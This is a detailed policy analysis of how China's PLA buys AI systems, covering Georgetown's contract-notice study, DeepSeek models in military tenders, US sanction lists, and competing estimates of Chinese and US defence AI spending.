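Bidding is laborious. The National University of Defense Technology's *电子投标注意事项* (2025), which comes from another of its tenders, requires a company to have a digital certificate for the PLA's procurement site and audited accounts for the previous three years. The university rejects bids that include the price in the technical part. It also bars representatives from arriving in a Tesla for the bid opening, which a representative must attend on campus at nine in the morning with an identity card.

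For the gyroscope machine, the university pays the winner 30 percent after signing, 65 percent after experts test and accept the machine, and the last 5 percent when a warranty of at least a year expires. On a contract for the full budget, the supplier would have to finance more than a million yuan of work until acceptance. The university also owns any intellectual property that arises from the contract, unless the law provides otherwise. That may matter little to a machine builder, but a software company would hesitate to develop code for the army that it also hoped to sell to civilian customers.

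After awarding a contract, the PLA usually publishes a notice that names the winner and up to three bidders, and often the price. It also publishes some contracts awarded to a single supplier without competition.

A small public contract may be worth this trouble if it leads to others that the PLA never advertises, but the evidence that it does is thin. McFaul and colleagues cite one pseudonymous post on the Chinese portal Sohu about how private firms become military suppliers. Small contracts do attract many bidders, but that would also happen in a crowded market where firms take any work they can get. Outsiders cannot measure the unadvertised contracts.

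### How Georgetown counted the suppliers

McFaul and colleagues give the most detailed public account of who wins Chinese military AI contracts, based on 2,857 AI-related award notices from January 2023 to December 2024. The buyer was the PLA in most of them and a defence conglomerate in some.

The researchers first searched for notices using several hundred Chinese keywords, from "neural network" to "swarm". They then checked each title against two more lists, one of words that point to AI and one of words that point away from it. Separately, they used OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1 mini to judge whether each notice fitted their definition. They accepted the result if the keywords and the model agreed; otherwise, a person read the notice and decided. They also used the model to extract the price, the winner and the rival bids, and checked a sample by hand.

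The study's broad definition also includes hardware that could carry AI systems and the collection or labelling of data, but excludes medical systems. Its word lists are crude, with "software", "data" and "server" in a title counting towards AI, and "equipment", "teaching" and "communication" counting against it. Errors probably occur in both directions, and the study gives no error rate.

Keyword choice alone can greatly change the count. Datenna's *Artificial Intelligence and the People's Liberation Army* (2025) searched more than 850,000 PLA records since 2020 for the Chinese words for "smart" and "intelligence". It flagged only 1,617 tenders, fewer than the Georgetown team found in two years of awards.

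### Who won

The Georgetown notices list 3,789 bidders, and 1,560 of them won at least one contract. The researchers credited subsidiaries' contracts to the parent organisations the subsidiaries named, then looked more closely at the 338 organisations that won two or more. They sorted these into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and nontraditional vendors, which are companies that do not report state ownership.

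| Repeat winners | Organisations | Contracts | Total of published prices | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned enterprises | 40 | about 410 | $242.9 million | $747,340 |
| Research institutions | 55 | 423 | $43.4 million | $161,438 |
| Nontraditional vendors | 243 | 764 | $100.8 million | $170,048 |

The number of contracts for state-owned enterprises is a calculation from their total, their average and the share of their notices without a price.

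Nontraditional vendors made up nearly three-quarters of the repeat winners and won the most contracts, but state-owned enterprises took about 63 percent of the money in the table. Eleven of the fifteen organisations with the most contracts were state conglomerates or research institutions with defence ties. The Chinese Academy of Sciences and its institutes won 92 contracts, CETC won 90, and the universities known as the seven sons of national defence won 114 between them. Only one nontraditional vendor, iFlytek Digital, won at least 20.

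The other 1,222 winners received one contract each, and the researchers did not classify them. Three-quarters of the repeat winners with fewer than ten contracts were nontraditional vendors, so the single-contract winners may well be mostly private too. If so, the private share of all the published contracts is higher than the 27 percent that the 764 represent.

The dataset contains no classified purchases. Including them would probably shift the results toward state-owned enterprises, which are still protected from competition in the largest weapons programmes. Only 2,090 notices gave a price, and these add up to $535.5 million over two years. CSET's estimate of PLA spending on AI, based on 343 contracts from 2020, has the same kind of gap.

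The ownership data are the other weak point, because the researchers relied on companies' own reports. The drone maker Sichuan Tengden counts as a nontraditional vendor, although a former deputy director of a state aircraft design institute founded it in 2016 and the governments of Fujian and Guangxi invested heavily in it. Tengden sold its TB-001 combat drone to the PLA Rocket Force, one of the first known cases of a company outside the state sector supplying the PLA with a complete military system. The speech-recognition company iFlytek owned iFlytek Digital until 2021, when it sold its shares to a group whose ultimate owners included iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues acknowledge that many nontraditional vendors almost certainly have indirect or hidden ties to the state.

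Nontraditional vendors are mostly new and small, but not necessarily independent. Two-thirds were founded after 2010, and they made up all but six of the 214 repeat winners with less than $10 million in registered capital.

### Did fusion bring them in?

McFaul and colleagues found that each type of supplier won between 61 and 63 percent of its recorded bids, which they argue challenges the view that state-owned enterprises face few rivals. These similar rates are weak evidence of competition, because the notices record only the three strongest bids and so leave out many failures. Success rates could also match if small firms bid mainly for small contracts and conglomerates for large ones, and the gap in average price suggests a pattern like this.

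Purchases seem to be growing. The PLA and its conglomerates published 1,039 AI-related awards between May and December 2023 and 1,249 in the same months of 2024. That is a 20 percent rise, although the study gives the increase as 16 percent. The awards' total value rose 12.5 percent, so the average contract became slightly smaller.

It is unclear whether military-civil fusion caused any of this, as McFaul and colleagues acknowledge. An unusually large group of 73 nontraditional vendors appeared between 2015 and 2017, just as Xi was promoting fusion. But local governments were also setting up guidance funds at a record pace then, and China's technology sector was booming independently of the army. Separating these causes would require comparable supplier data from before the policy, but the Georgetown data begin in 2023.

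Of the 331 repeat winners with a known headquarters, 97 are in Beijing and only five are in Zhejiang, the province where Alibaba and DeepSeek are based. The companies that build China's most famous models may sell almost nothing to the PLA, but their models can still reach it.

### The DeepSeek case

DeepSeek publishes the weights of its main language models, the numbers learned in training, so anyone can download them. A contractor can install a model on a server inside a military network, connect it to a unit's documents, add an interface and sell the result. DeepSeek need not take part, be paid or even know about it.

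Within about six months in 2025, dozens of PLA procurement documents asked specifically for tools that use DeepSeek's models, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Reuters found about a dozen tenders that mentioned them, as Taiwan News (2025) reported. The two counts probably differ because the searches covered different documents. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes one of the requests, for a system to command groups of unmanned vehicles.

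Private companies won most of the contracts that Jamestown examined. One of the largest went to Shanxi 100 Trust Information Technology, a private firm with clearance for classified projects. Its contracts with the PLA and defence conglomerates, worth tens of millions of yuan, were all for AI hardware, as the model itself is free. The firm's machines run mainly on Huawei processors.

The published records do not document any contract with DeepSeek itself, or any help from its engineers in adapting a model for military use. Other evidence is suggestive at best. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, met Xi at a symposium in February 2025. In the same month NORINCO unveiled the P60, a military vehicle that could drive itself at 50 kilometres an hour and, according to NDTV's *Robot Dogs, AI Drone Swarms*, ran on DeepSeek. But NORINCO could have installed the model without DeepSeek's help. DroneXL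 (2025) reported that neither company replied when Reuters asked about military use of AI, but their silence does not show whether they were cooperating.

A tender also shows only that a unit wanted something. In November 2024, according to The Jerusalem Post, the PLA invited bids to supply robot dogs that would use AI to scout as a group, but Reuters could not establish whether the PLA ever received them.

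Opinion of DeepSeek's models is mixed within the Chinese defence establishment. A senior designer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute, who worked on the J-15 and J-35 fighters, said that his team was using DeepSeek. Researchers at the National University of Defense Technology praised it for use in electronic warfare. But experts at the PLA's artillery academy considered the R1 model too large for small drones and other small vehicles. They found that the more compact V3 reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave risky tactical advice, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other evaluations from defence institutes used samples too small for firm conclusions.

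Procurement records understate how much civilian AI the PLA can use, because a free model adds nothing to recorded spending. A model's spread through the PLA is also weak evidence of its developer's intentions.

### Which links Washington acts on

The United States has three main tools against companies and universities with links to the PLA. The Entity List, kept by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, requires sellers to get a licence before shipping controlled American goods or technology to a listed organisation. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies restricts the Pentagon's own dealings with them and serves as a warning to investors and customers, but does not by itself block trade. The Treasury's rules on outbound investment, in force since January 2025, ban some American investments in Chinese chip, quantum and AI companies and require investors to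 report others.

Several organisations in the Georgetown data were on the Entity List before or during the study period. The 54th Research Institute of CETC has been on it since at least 2016 and won seven contracts. The Shenyang Institute of Automation, part of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was added in June 2022 and won four contracts. Another CETC institute, which won five, was added in December 2022, when U.S. officials cited its role in developing and acquiring AI chips for the military.

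The list restricts what an organisation can buy from America, not what it can sell to the PLA, so winning a Chinese contract after being listed does not mean that the listing failed. A fair test would be whether the organisation's products became worse or more expensive, which award notices don't show.

Alibaba and Baidu are harder to judge than a CETC institute because most of their business is civilian. Baidu helped organise a machine-reading contest for the PLA, which is a direct but small link. Alibaba releases its Qwen models for download, and it declined to comment when Reuters asked about their military use. If an army contractor installs Qwen, the PLA is using Alibaba's technology even though Alibaba has sold it nothing. A list of every developer whose model the PLA uses would have to include anyone who publishes a good model. A list limited to suppliers would need evidence of a contract,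 a research agreement or shared ownership. U.S. agencies revise these lists often, so an earlier check of a company's status may be out of date by the day of a deal.

### How wide should restrictions be?

The vast majority of the nontraditional vendors and research institutions in the Georgetown data were not under U.S. sanctions. Advocates of wider restrictions can take this as proof that the lists are far too short. If Washington blocks a conglomerate's research institute, the PLA can turn to hundreds of other suppliers, some of which can still buy American components, raise American money or work with American laboratories. Ownership is also often opaque. iFlytek Digital, for example, separated on paper from a listed company while the same executives remained behind it. Advocates can therefore argue that restricting whole categories is safer than waiting for proof against each firm.

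The same finding shows why longer lists may achieve little. Many suppliers are small and new, and a company with a few contracts can close and reopen under another name faster than officials can gather evidence against it. The average contract of a nontraditional vendor was worth $170,048, so even after a successful listing, the PLA may easily replace what it loses.

Controls on advanced chips avoid the problem of identifying each supplier, and the Emerging Technology Observatory uses PLA tenders to argue for them. But the controls are most effective against training large models, and the PLA can run a published model with far less computing power. PLA researchers credit DeepSeek with making advanced reasoning possible on Huawei's weaker processors. That claim partly reflects national pride, and the Jamestown Foundation notes that shortages of computing power and training chips remain.

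In September 2024 a U.S. House committee reported that federal research money had gone to researchers and institutions with close ties to China's defence sector, citing Shanghai Jiao Tong and Tsinghua universities. The University of Michigan then ended its partnership with Shanghai Jiao Tong, and the University of California, Berkeley, ended its partnership with Tsinghua. In the Georgetown data, Shanghai Jiao Tong won 15 AI-related contracts and Tsinghua won seven, which supports the committee's concern.

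Many more institutions would meet the same test. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that rates Chinese universities by their defence ties, rated 14 of the 51 universities with at least two contracts as medium or low risk and had no entry for eight. East China Normal University, which it rated low risk, won five contracts, including one for software that helps unmanned vehicles interpret their surroundings. Such a contract is evidence about one research group in a large university, not about other departments or most of the computer scientists.

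McFaul and colleagues warn that blanket bans could disrupt productive research and isolate American scientists, and that measures without allied support could weaken American companies. They want officials to assess each institution on the evidence. This would be slow, and Bresnick told the *Wall Street Journal*, in remarks that CSET published, that there was momentum toward the "sledgehammer approach because it's easy". His colleague McFaul said in the same article that the range of technologies in the data showed the limits of America's ability to constrain the PLA's modernisation.

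The evidence supports action against particular laboratories and suppliers with a record of military work. It gives much weaker support for action against whole universities, which would certainly damage open research and might deprive the PLA of only one small contract. Sanctions based on public contract notices could also reduce the evidence available. If winning a published contract regularly leads to U.S. sanctions, companies will ask the PLA not to publish awards, and the PLA will have good reason to agree.

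## How much public money does China put into AI, and how much of it is military?

Contract notices cover only what the PLA chooses to publish, and no public Chinese budget has a line for AI, civilian or military. To estimate a total, researchers have to start from a published sum, such as the finance ministry's science spending, and estimate what share of it went to AI. The best-known estimates range from $138 million to $70 billion, mainly because they cover different things.

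The Chinese government probably spent a few billion dollars on AI research in 2018. The military share is much less certain. The usual figure for the PLA's purchases of AI, "more than $1.6 billion" a year, is based on a small sample of contracts from 2020.

### The $70 billion claim

In July 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the U.S. Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, said that China had "a lot of purse strings" and Russia had "a lot of desire" (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2018). She estimated that total spending on AI systems in China was $12 billion in 2017 and would reach "at least $70 billion by 2020" (Pawlyk, 2018), which implies growth of at least 80 percent a year.

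Jamieson gave no method for the number, and nobody has published one since. MIT Technology Review called its origin "something of a mystery". Acharya and Arnold point out that Jamieson mentioned neither government money nor research. "Total spending" on AI systems could include a bank's purchase of face-recognition software. But the number circulated in Washington as a forecast of Chinese government spending, and commentators often ignored the difference. In July 2019, an opinion article in *The Hill* compared the $70 billion with the roughly $4 billion that the Pentagon reportedly planned to spend on AI research.

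The figure is not credible as a forecast of government research spending. Chinese central and local governments reported spending 436.7 billion yuan ($63.3 billion) on all research and development in 2018, about 10 percent more than in 2017. Two more years of growth at that rate would have brought the total to about $77 billion in 2020, and AI would have had to account for nine-tenths of that to match the figure. If Jamieson meant all public and private spending on AI systems in China, outsiders cannot check the figure because she did not say what it included.

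Another high estimate, in Allen's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), had a clearer basis. Allen wrote that Chinese government spending on AI was "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars" and noted that at least two regional governments had each committed 100 billion yuan. These were probably the Tianjin and Shanghai guidance funds, whose targets totaled about $29 billion, so "tens of billions" fairly describes what officials had announced. Spread over ten years, though, even the full targets would amount to less than $3 billion a year.

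### The civilian estimate

Acharya and Arnold tried to calculate a yearly figure for government AI research. They worked from the finance ministry's spending report for 2018 and converted at 6.9 yuan to the dollar:

1. The ministry reported 64.9 billion yuan for basic research, 175.7 billion for applied research and 196.0 billion for "technical research and development", which they read as experimental development.
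2. For the AI share of basic research, they used the National Natural Science Foundation's grants. Their keyword search had given 3.1 percent. The Foundation's own figures for its largest programme gave 1.2 percent for AI, or 3.2 percent with automation included. They settled on 1 to 3 percent, which comes to between 0.65 and 2 billion yuan.
3. For the AI share of everything else, they used the National Key R&D Programs. They reviewed 40 calls for proposals, which offered 13.6 billion yuan for 594 projects. Only 22 projects passed a strict test, such as an explicit mention of AI. On a loose test, under which a word like "smart" or "robot" was enough, 85 passed.
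4. The calls did not give a budget for each project, so the researchers divided each programme's money equally among its projects. AI then received 3 percent of the money on the strict test and 13 percent on the loose one. They lowered the 13 to 10 because much of that money was for robots and "smart" infrastructure.
5. Between 3 and 10 percent of the 371.8 billion yuan for applied research and development is 11 to 37 billion yuan. With basic research, the total is 11.7 to 39 billion yuan, or $1.7 billion to $5.7 billion.

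About 95 percent of the result comes from the Key R&D Programs' share. The two researchers applied that share to a whole budget, but the calls they reviewed offered less than 4 percent as much money as that budget, and the rest could look different. The calls also date from October 2018 to August 2019, and few of them can have led to any spending in 2018.

The estimate depends heavily on the share used. The top of the range would have been about $7.3 billion if Acharya and Arnold had kept their 13 percent, and the bottom would have fallen to about $0.5 billion if they had used the 0.7 percent that Colvin and colleagues found in much the same programmes.

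Other choices affect the total less. China's statistics bureau put government research spending in 2017 about 13 percent below the finance ministry's figure, a small difference compared with the gap between 3 and 10 percent. The share used for basic research seems reasonable, since 3.2 percent of Chinese academic articles in 2018 had AI terms in their titles or abstracts, but basic research adds too little to affect the total much.

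The method can rule out very large figures, but it cannot determine whether the true figure was $1 billion or $6 billion. An AI total of $20 billion would have taken nearly a third of the government's reported research spending, which also had to cover aircraft, medicine, energy and everything else. The government is also unlikely to have hidden that much civilian research, because, as Acharya and Arnold observe, the drive to raise research spending gives Chinese officials a reason to overstate it.

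### The unexplained 308.8 billion yuan

The military estimate starts with a gap in the same accounts. The ministry reported 832.7 billion yuan of spending on science and technology in 2018, but its line items add up to only 523.9 billion. The remaining 308.8 billion yuan ($44.8 billion) has no stated purpose. In a 2014 article in *Science*, Yutao Sun and Cong Cao attributed similar undisclosed central government spending to China's defence agencies, and Acharya and Arnold followed this approach for the 2018 gap.

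They supposed that all 308.8 billion yuan might be military and that about 60 percent of it paid for R&D, which gives 185 billion yuan ($27 billion). They then assumed that between 1 and 10 percent of that R&D money went to AI, which gives 1.8 to 19 billion yuan ($0.3 billion to $2.7 billion).

| Part of the 2018 budget | Total (billion yuan) | AI share | AI spending (billion yuan) | AI spending (billion dollars) |
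|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic research | 64.9 | 1–3% | 0.65–2 | 0.09–0.29 |
| Applied research and experimental development | 371.8 | 3–10% | 11–37 | 1.6–5.4 |
| Military R&D (presumed) | 185 | 1–10% | 1.8–19 | 0.3–2.7 |
| Total | 621.7 | | 13.5–57.5 | 2.0–8.4 |

Acharya and Arnold have "very low certainty" in the military row and in the total, and they ask readers to use the figures only as orders of magnitude. They are much more confident that the government was not spending tens of billions a year.

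Every step of the military calculation is open to doubt, starting with the assumption that the unexplained money was military. They themselves consider it "highly unlikely" that all of it was. Only 88 billion yuan came from the central government, and Sun and Cao's argument did not cover local governments, which spent the rest. Acharya and Arnold included the local money partly because the central government's undisclosed spending had fallen from 105.9 billion yuan in 2011, and they doubted that defence science had shrunk. (One of their notes gives the local part as 300 billion yuan, but it must have been about 221 billion if the total was 308.8 billion.)

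If only the central money was military, the same method gives about $80 million to $770 million. The published low estimate of $0.3 billion is not a true minimum, because it applies the lowest AI share to the highest possible military budget.

The 60 percent for R&D also comes from Sun and Cao, who estimated that research made up 60.9 billion of the 105.9 billion yuan in 2011. Acharya and Arnold applied the ratio to a year for which they had no such breakdown. If the share was actually 50 percent, the top of the range would fall from $2.7 billion to $2.2 billion. To check whether their figure for military research spending was plausible, they calculated that it implied growth of 17 percent a year since 2011. Reported public research spending had grown by 12.7 percent a year over a similar period. At that slower rate, military research spending would have reached about 140 billion yuan in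 2018, and a tenth of it would be $2 billion.

The AI share is the least certain assumption. Acharya and Arnold took it from the civilian programmes because they had no evidence that the military spent a much larger or smaller share on AI. The PLA's enthusiasm for intelligentization suggests a higher share. But the share could be lower, because military research budgets also pay for engines, missiles and submarines, and building and testing a prototype engine can cost far more than writing software. If the PLA had spent a fifth of its research money on AI, the top of the range would be $5.4 billion.

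These figures also provide very little evidence of how much of China's AI research is military. In the table, the military share is about 13 percent of the total at the low end and a third at the high end. But Acharya and Arnold assumed that military and civilian agencies devoted similar shares of their research to AI, so the split between military and civilian AI mostly reflects the split between the two research budgets. MIT Technology Review reported that most of China's AI money seemed to go to non-military research, and later amended the article to be more cautious about the military estimate.

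Even an exact figure for defence research would leave out civilian grants whose results the PLA later uses.

### What a stricter definition does

Colvin and colleagues looked for Chinese spending comparable with the official U.S. figure for civilian AI research. They counted only central government money for AI research and development that they had good reason to believe would be spent. They found $138 million for 2018.

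They took their definition of AI from the U.S. programme that coordinates federal computing research. The programme has eleven categories, and a project counts as AI only if it does not mainly belong in another. A robot that uses machine vision counts as robotics, and a drone swarm as a networked physical system. This leaves little more than algorithms, software agents and chips designed for AI in the AI category.

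Colvin and colleagues set their results beside figures they drew from the Georgetown study, before any scaling up to the national budget:

| Channel, 2018 | Colvin and colleagues | Share of money examined | Acharya and Arnold | Share of money examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Science Foundation | $32 million | 1.0% | $18–54 million | 1.1–3.2% |
| Key R&D Programs | $24 million | 0.7% | $62–267 million | 3–13% |
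| AI megaproject | $82 million | 63% | $131 million | 100% |
| Total | $138 million | | $211–452 million | |

Most of the difference between the two estimates comes from how they define AI. In the Key R&D Programs, Colvin and colleagues examined about 60 percent more money than Acharya and Arnold, the Georgetown researchers, but found less money for AI. Their keyword search returned 61 projects, many of which had little or nothing to do with AI. They classed 11 as AI and put another 33, worth 610 million yuan, under headings such as robotics, data management and networking. Counting those 33 as AI would raise the share from 0.7 to 3.5 percent, close to the 3 percent that Acharya and Arnold found on their strict test.

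The megaproject accounts for $82 million of the $138 million, or 59 percent, and is the least reliable part of the estimate. Colvin and colleagues judged that 10 of its 16 research tasks were AI. They didn't know how the ministry had divided the 870 million yuan, so they gave each task an equal share. They also assumed that the budget covered the project's whole life, so spending in a single year would be considerably less than $82 million.

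The $138 million for China covers only a few funding channels, while the U.S. request for the same category, $654.4 million for 2020, covers the whole federal government outside defence, so the two figures don't show that the United States was outspending China almost five to one. Colvin and colleagues call their figure a lower bound and chose not to scale it up. The channels they could examine in full account for about a tenth of China's civilian government research. They had picked channels already known to fund AI, so applying those channels' AI share to the other nine-tenths would probably overstate the total.

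Acharya and Arnold use a looser definition, which raises the $138 million to $211–452 million. They then scale up by applying the shares to the national budget, which gives $1.7–5.7 billion, roughly eight to thirteen times as much. A reader can accept their definition but reject the scaling.

The strict definition suits a comparison of civilian research but is a poor measure of military interest. Colvin and colleagues excluded six megaproject tasks, including the one on unmanned systems and another on skilled manipulation by autonomous machines. Counting military AI by the same rules would leave out most drones and ground robots, and therefore much of what the PLA means by intelligentization.

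### From 343 contracts to $1.6 billion

The estimate that people quote most often for the PLA covers purchases rather than research. Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy (2021), in *Harnessed Lightning*, another Georgetown study, derived it as follows:

1. They collected 66,207 notices that the PLA and defence conglomerates had published between 30 March and 1 December 2020. Of these, 21,086 announced contract awards, and 18,354 of the awards were public.
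2. They searched the titles of the public awards for 14 keywords, including "algorithm", "unmanned" and "AI", and found 523. They removed 180 that had no clear connection to AI, such as automatic drilling equipment. The remaining 343 made up 1.9 percent of the public awards.
3. China's official defence budget for 2021 was $209 billion. In 2017, the last year with published details, 41 percent of the budget went on equipment. They assumed that the share had not changed, which gives about $86 billion.
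4. They multiplied $86 billion by 1.9 percent to get $1.6 billion.

CSET still gave "more than $1.6 billion" on its web page for the study in August 2026.

Fedasiuk and colleagues describe the figure as a minimum. The most expensive AI projects are probably classified, and about an eighth of the awards in their collection were not public. They also expected much of the money for a technology as new as AI to go to research rather than finished products. Both are good reasons to think the PLA spends more on AI than public contracts show.

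But the calculation could also produce too high a figure, because it treats AI's share of contracts as its share of the money. The public awards ranged from toilet seats and ball bearings to complete combat drones, and each counted once. If a unit signed 98 ordinary contracts worth $1 million each and two AI contracts worth $240,000 each, the average price in the study, AI would make up 2 percent of the contracts but only 0.5 percent of the spending. The $86 billion also covers warships and fighters, which rarely appear in public notices. If AI's share of those programmes is smaller than its share of small purchases, 1.9 percent is too high.

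The gap is similar but much smaller in the civilian Key R&D Programs, where projects that Colvin and colleagues classed as AI made up 0.9 percent of all projects and 0.7 percent of the money.

Very little of the $1.6 billion comes from observed prices. Of the 343 contracts, 205 had a published price, totaling about $49 million. (A note in the study also gives this sum as 3.5 billion yuan, apparently an error for about 350 million.) If the other 138 cost the same on average and the PLA bought at the same rate all year, the total would be a little over $120 million. The rest of the estimate assumes that the PLA's unseen spending resembles its public contracts.

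The share also depends on which buyers are counted. Most of the public awards came from defence conglomerates, academies and other bodies, while the PLA's five service branches made only 3,726 of them. AI accounted for 5 percent of the service branches' contracts and about 1 percent of everyone else's. Fedasiuk and colleagues combined the two groups, although a conglomerate's factory purchases, such as ball bearings, don't come directly from the PLA's equipment budget. The table shows how the estimate changes with different choices from the same data.

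| Contracts counted | Share | Share of $86 billion |
|---|---|---|
| As published: 343 of 18,354 | 1.9% | $1.6 billion |
| All 523 keyword matches | 2.85% | $2.5 billion |
| Without the 121 contracts for autonomous vehicles | 1.2% | $1.0 billion |
| Service branches only: 188 of 3,726 | 5.0% | $4.3 billion |
| All other buyers: 155 of 14,628 | 1.1% | $0.9 billion |

The third row comes closest to a narrow count of AI spending, though it leaves out some vehicle contracts for software that a narrow count should include. The classification was also uncertain. When Fedasiuk and colleagues checked their categories with a language-model tool, its labels matched theirs in half of the cases at first and in 62 percent after they revised some labels.

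The service-branch row may be the best guide to what the armed services themselves buy, but the share in that row varied from 3.9 percent in the Strategic Support Force, which then handled space, cyber and information warfare, to 8.5 percent in the Ground Force. The Rocket Force's 5.8 percent represents only four contracts. None of the rows adjusts for the difference between a share of contracts and a share of money.

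Fedasiuk and colleagues compared their floor of $1.6 billion with Acharya and Arnold's maximum of $2.7 billion for military AI research, and concluded that PLA spending on AI was in the low billions and probably on a par with the U.S. military's. But the $2.7 billion covers only research in 2018, while the $1.6 billion is for equipment about three years later, so the $2.7 billion is not an upper limit on the PLA's total AI spending. If the two kinds of spending were entirely separate, it would be more reasonable to add them, which gives $1.9 billion to $4.3 billion. Equipment budgets often pay for some development too, though, so the sum may count some of the money twice. It is still plausible that PLA spending was in the low billions.

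### The same sum for 2026

No estimate of the PLA's total AI spending appears to have replaced the 2021 figure of $1.6 billion. McFaul and colleagues counted $535.5 million in visible contracts over 2023 and 2024, but their count leaves out everything the PLA did not publish or price. It is a more reliable minimum than the 2021 figure because it does not depend on scaling up, but it is much less complete.

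One way to update the older estimate is to put in the latest defence budget. China plans to spend 1.9096 trillion yuan ($276.8 billion) on defence in 2026, according to AFP's *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). If 41 percent of that still goes on equipment, the equipment budget is about 783 billion yuan, or $113 billion. AI spending would then be:

- at 2 percent, about 16 billion yuan, or $2.3 billion;
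- at 5 percent, about 39 billion yuan, or $5.7 billion.

These are illustrations, not estimates. The 2 percent is AI's share of all public awards in 2020, rounded up, and the 5 percent is the service branches' share that year. Nobody has published an equivalent share for 2026. It has probably risen, since the PLA has bought systems that use language models such as DeepSeek's, and it bought hardly any such systems in 2020. But free models can also keep recorded AI spending low.

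If the share had stayed at 1.9 percent, the result would be about $2.2 billion. The rise from $1.6 billion would come entirely from the larger budget and the exchange rate, and would not show whether the PLA had become more interested in AI. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* puts the official 2025 budget at about $246.5 billion, so the budget grew by about 12 percent in dollars between 2025 and 2026. In yuan it grew by only 7 percent, slightly less than the 7.2 percent of each of the previous three years, according to Defense News's *China amps up its 2026 defense budget by 7%* (2026).

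The 41 percent figure for equipment is nine years old, but an error in it would change the result less than an error in the AI share. With equipment at 35 percent of the budget, the lower illustration falls to $1.9 billion, and at 50 percent it rises to $2.8 billion. Raising the AI share from 2 to 5 percent more than doubles the result.

Undeclared research and classified programmes have historically pushed China's military spending nearly a third above the reported figure, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank. Raising the illustrations by a third would give about $3 billion and $7.5 billion. This assumes that AI takes the same share of the undeclared money as of ordinary equipment purchases. Its share could easily be larger, because Fedasiuk and colleagues expected much of the PLA's AI spending to be in undeclared research and classified programmes.

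## How much does the United States spend on defence AI?

The Pentagon publishes its budget line by line, but there is no agreed total for its AI spending. Requests and estimates for AI in the narrow sense, which excludes drones, were roughly $1 billion to $2 billion a year from 2020 to 2026. For fiscal year 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, the Trump administration asked Congress for $58.5 billion for AI and military command networks, and another $54.0 billion for drones and other autonomous systems. By early December 2026 Congress had approved neither sum, and about three-quarters of the money depended on a separate bill that was very unlikely to pass.

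### Where AI sits in a Pentagon budget

Congress funds the Pentagon through separate accounts. The research, development, test and evaluation account covers work from basic science to prototypes. Procurement covers finished equipment, and operations and maintenance covers running costs such as fuel, repairs and computing services.

All of these accounts fund AI, usually as part of a larger program. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and National Security* (2019) found AI research under way in intelligence, logistics, cyber operations, command and control, and several kinds of vehicle. If the Navy adds target-recognition software to a torpedo during a general upgrade, the budget includes the software's cost in the torpedo's line and doesn't list it separately.

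Some of the spending is also secret. The 2027 request includes $2.4 billion for "AI-Enabled Deterrence", but the *Mandatory Budget Overview* (2026) from the Department of War, as the Trump administration now calls the Defense Department, gives no details because they are classified at a higher level. That total is at least public, whereas outsiders can't tell how much AI there is in programmes with no public budget line.

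Congress tried to get a full list of military AI projects by requiring the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to produce a first inventory in 2021. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the result. According to Nextgov's *DOD's AI portfolio skews toward research, GAO reports* (2022), the Navy had 215 projects, the second-highest count. The Air Force had 80, the Marine Corps 33, and commands and agencies outside the services about 125. Procurement money paid for about 39 of the Navy's projects and only eight of those outside the services, so research dominated the list.

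As with the PLA's contracts, the number of projects is a poor measure of spending. The inventory also left out classified projects and everything funded through operations and maintenance, because the Pentagon could not yet track AI budgets in that much detail. Officials promised to fill the gaps in later phases, but GAO found that they had no high-level plan for completing the inventory.

Leaving out operations money would distort a count even more today. The largest AI item in the 2027 request is $46 billion, of which $12.3 billion is in operations and maintenance. An inventory that followed the 2021 rules would omit more than a quarter of that item.

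### The figures from 2020 to 2026

Two sets of figures for fiscal 2020 agree fairly well. Arms Control Today reported that the Pentagon requested $0.9 billion for AI and $3.7 billion for unmanned systems. Georgetown's CSET put that year's spending at $0.8 billion to $1.3 billion for AI and $1.7 billion to $3.5 billion for unmanned and autonomous systems. Under a broad definition of defence AI that includes both categories, the Pentagon's request was $4.6 billion and CSET's estimate was $2.5 billion to $4.8 billion.

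*U.S. Military Investments in Autonomy and AI* (Konaev, Chahal and colleagues, 2020), CSET's main study of the subject, used only the Pentagon's research budget. Most of the AI and autonomy research it found was for unmanned vehicles, decision support, information processing and targeting. According to a summary by ExecutiveGov, basic AI research was smaller than earlier estimates had suggested, and the researchers asked the Pentagon to be clearer about its overall funding.

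A single programme can noticeably change the figure for unmanned systems. The Navy wanted to raise its spending on large unmanned surface vessels from $49 million in 2019 to $447 million in 2020, about an eighth of the $3.7 billion total for unmanned systems.

The Pentagon requested about $1.8 billion a year for AI in fiscal 2024 and 2025, according to its budget summaries. For 2026 it requested $13.4 billion for "AI and autonomy", the first time it had given these capabilities a dedicated budget line, according to CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Seeks $13.4 bn for AI and Autonomy FY 2026 Budget Request* (2025). Because the 2026 figure includes autonomy as well as AI, the increase does not show that spending on AI grew sevenfold in a year.

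Most of the apparent jump came from adding vehicles to the category. Aerial drones accounted for $9.4 billion, surface vessels for $1.7 billion, underwater systems for $734 million and ground vehicles for $210 million, which together make up about $12 billion, or 90 percent of the total. Software and integration across these domains accounted for $1.2 billion, and AI and automation technologies for another $200 million. Excluding vehicles, the 2026 figure is therefore about $1.4 billion, which still includes some software used only to run drones.

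The $1.4 billion is lower than the previous year's $1.8 billion, but it doesn't show a cut, because the Pentagon may have excluded AI work in other programmes from the new category. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) describes the same $13.4 billion as money for autonomous systems, which is a better label.

| Fiscal year | Basis | AI in the narrow sense | Drones and other autonomous systems |
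|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Request | $0.9 billion | $3.7 billion |
| 2020 | CSET estimate | $0.8–1.3 billion | $1.7–3.5 billion |
| 2024 | Request | $1.8 billion | not included |
| 2025 | Request | $1.8 billion | not included |
| 2026 | Request | about $1.4 billion | about $12.0 billion |
| 2027 | Request | $58.5 billion, with command networks | $54.0 billion |

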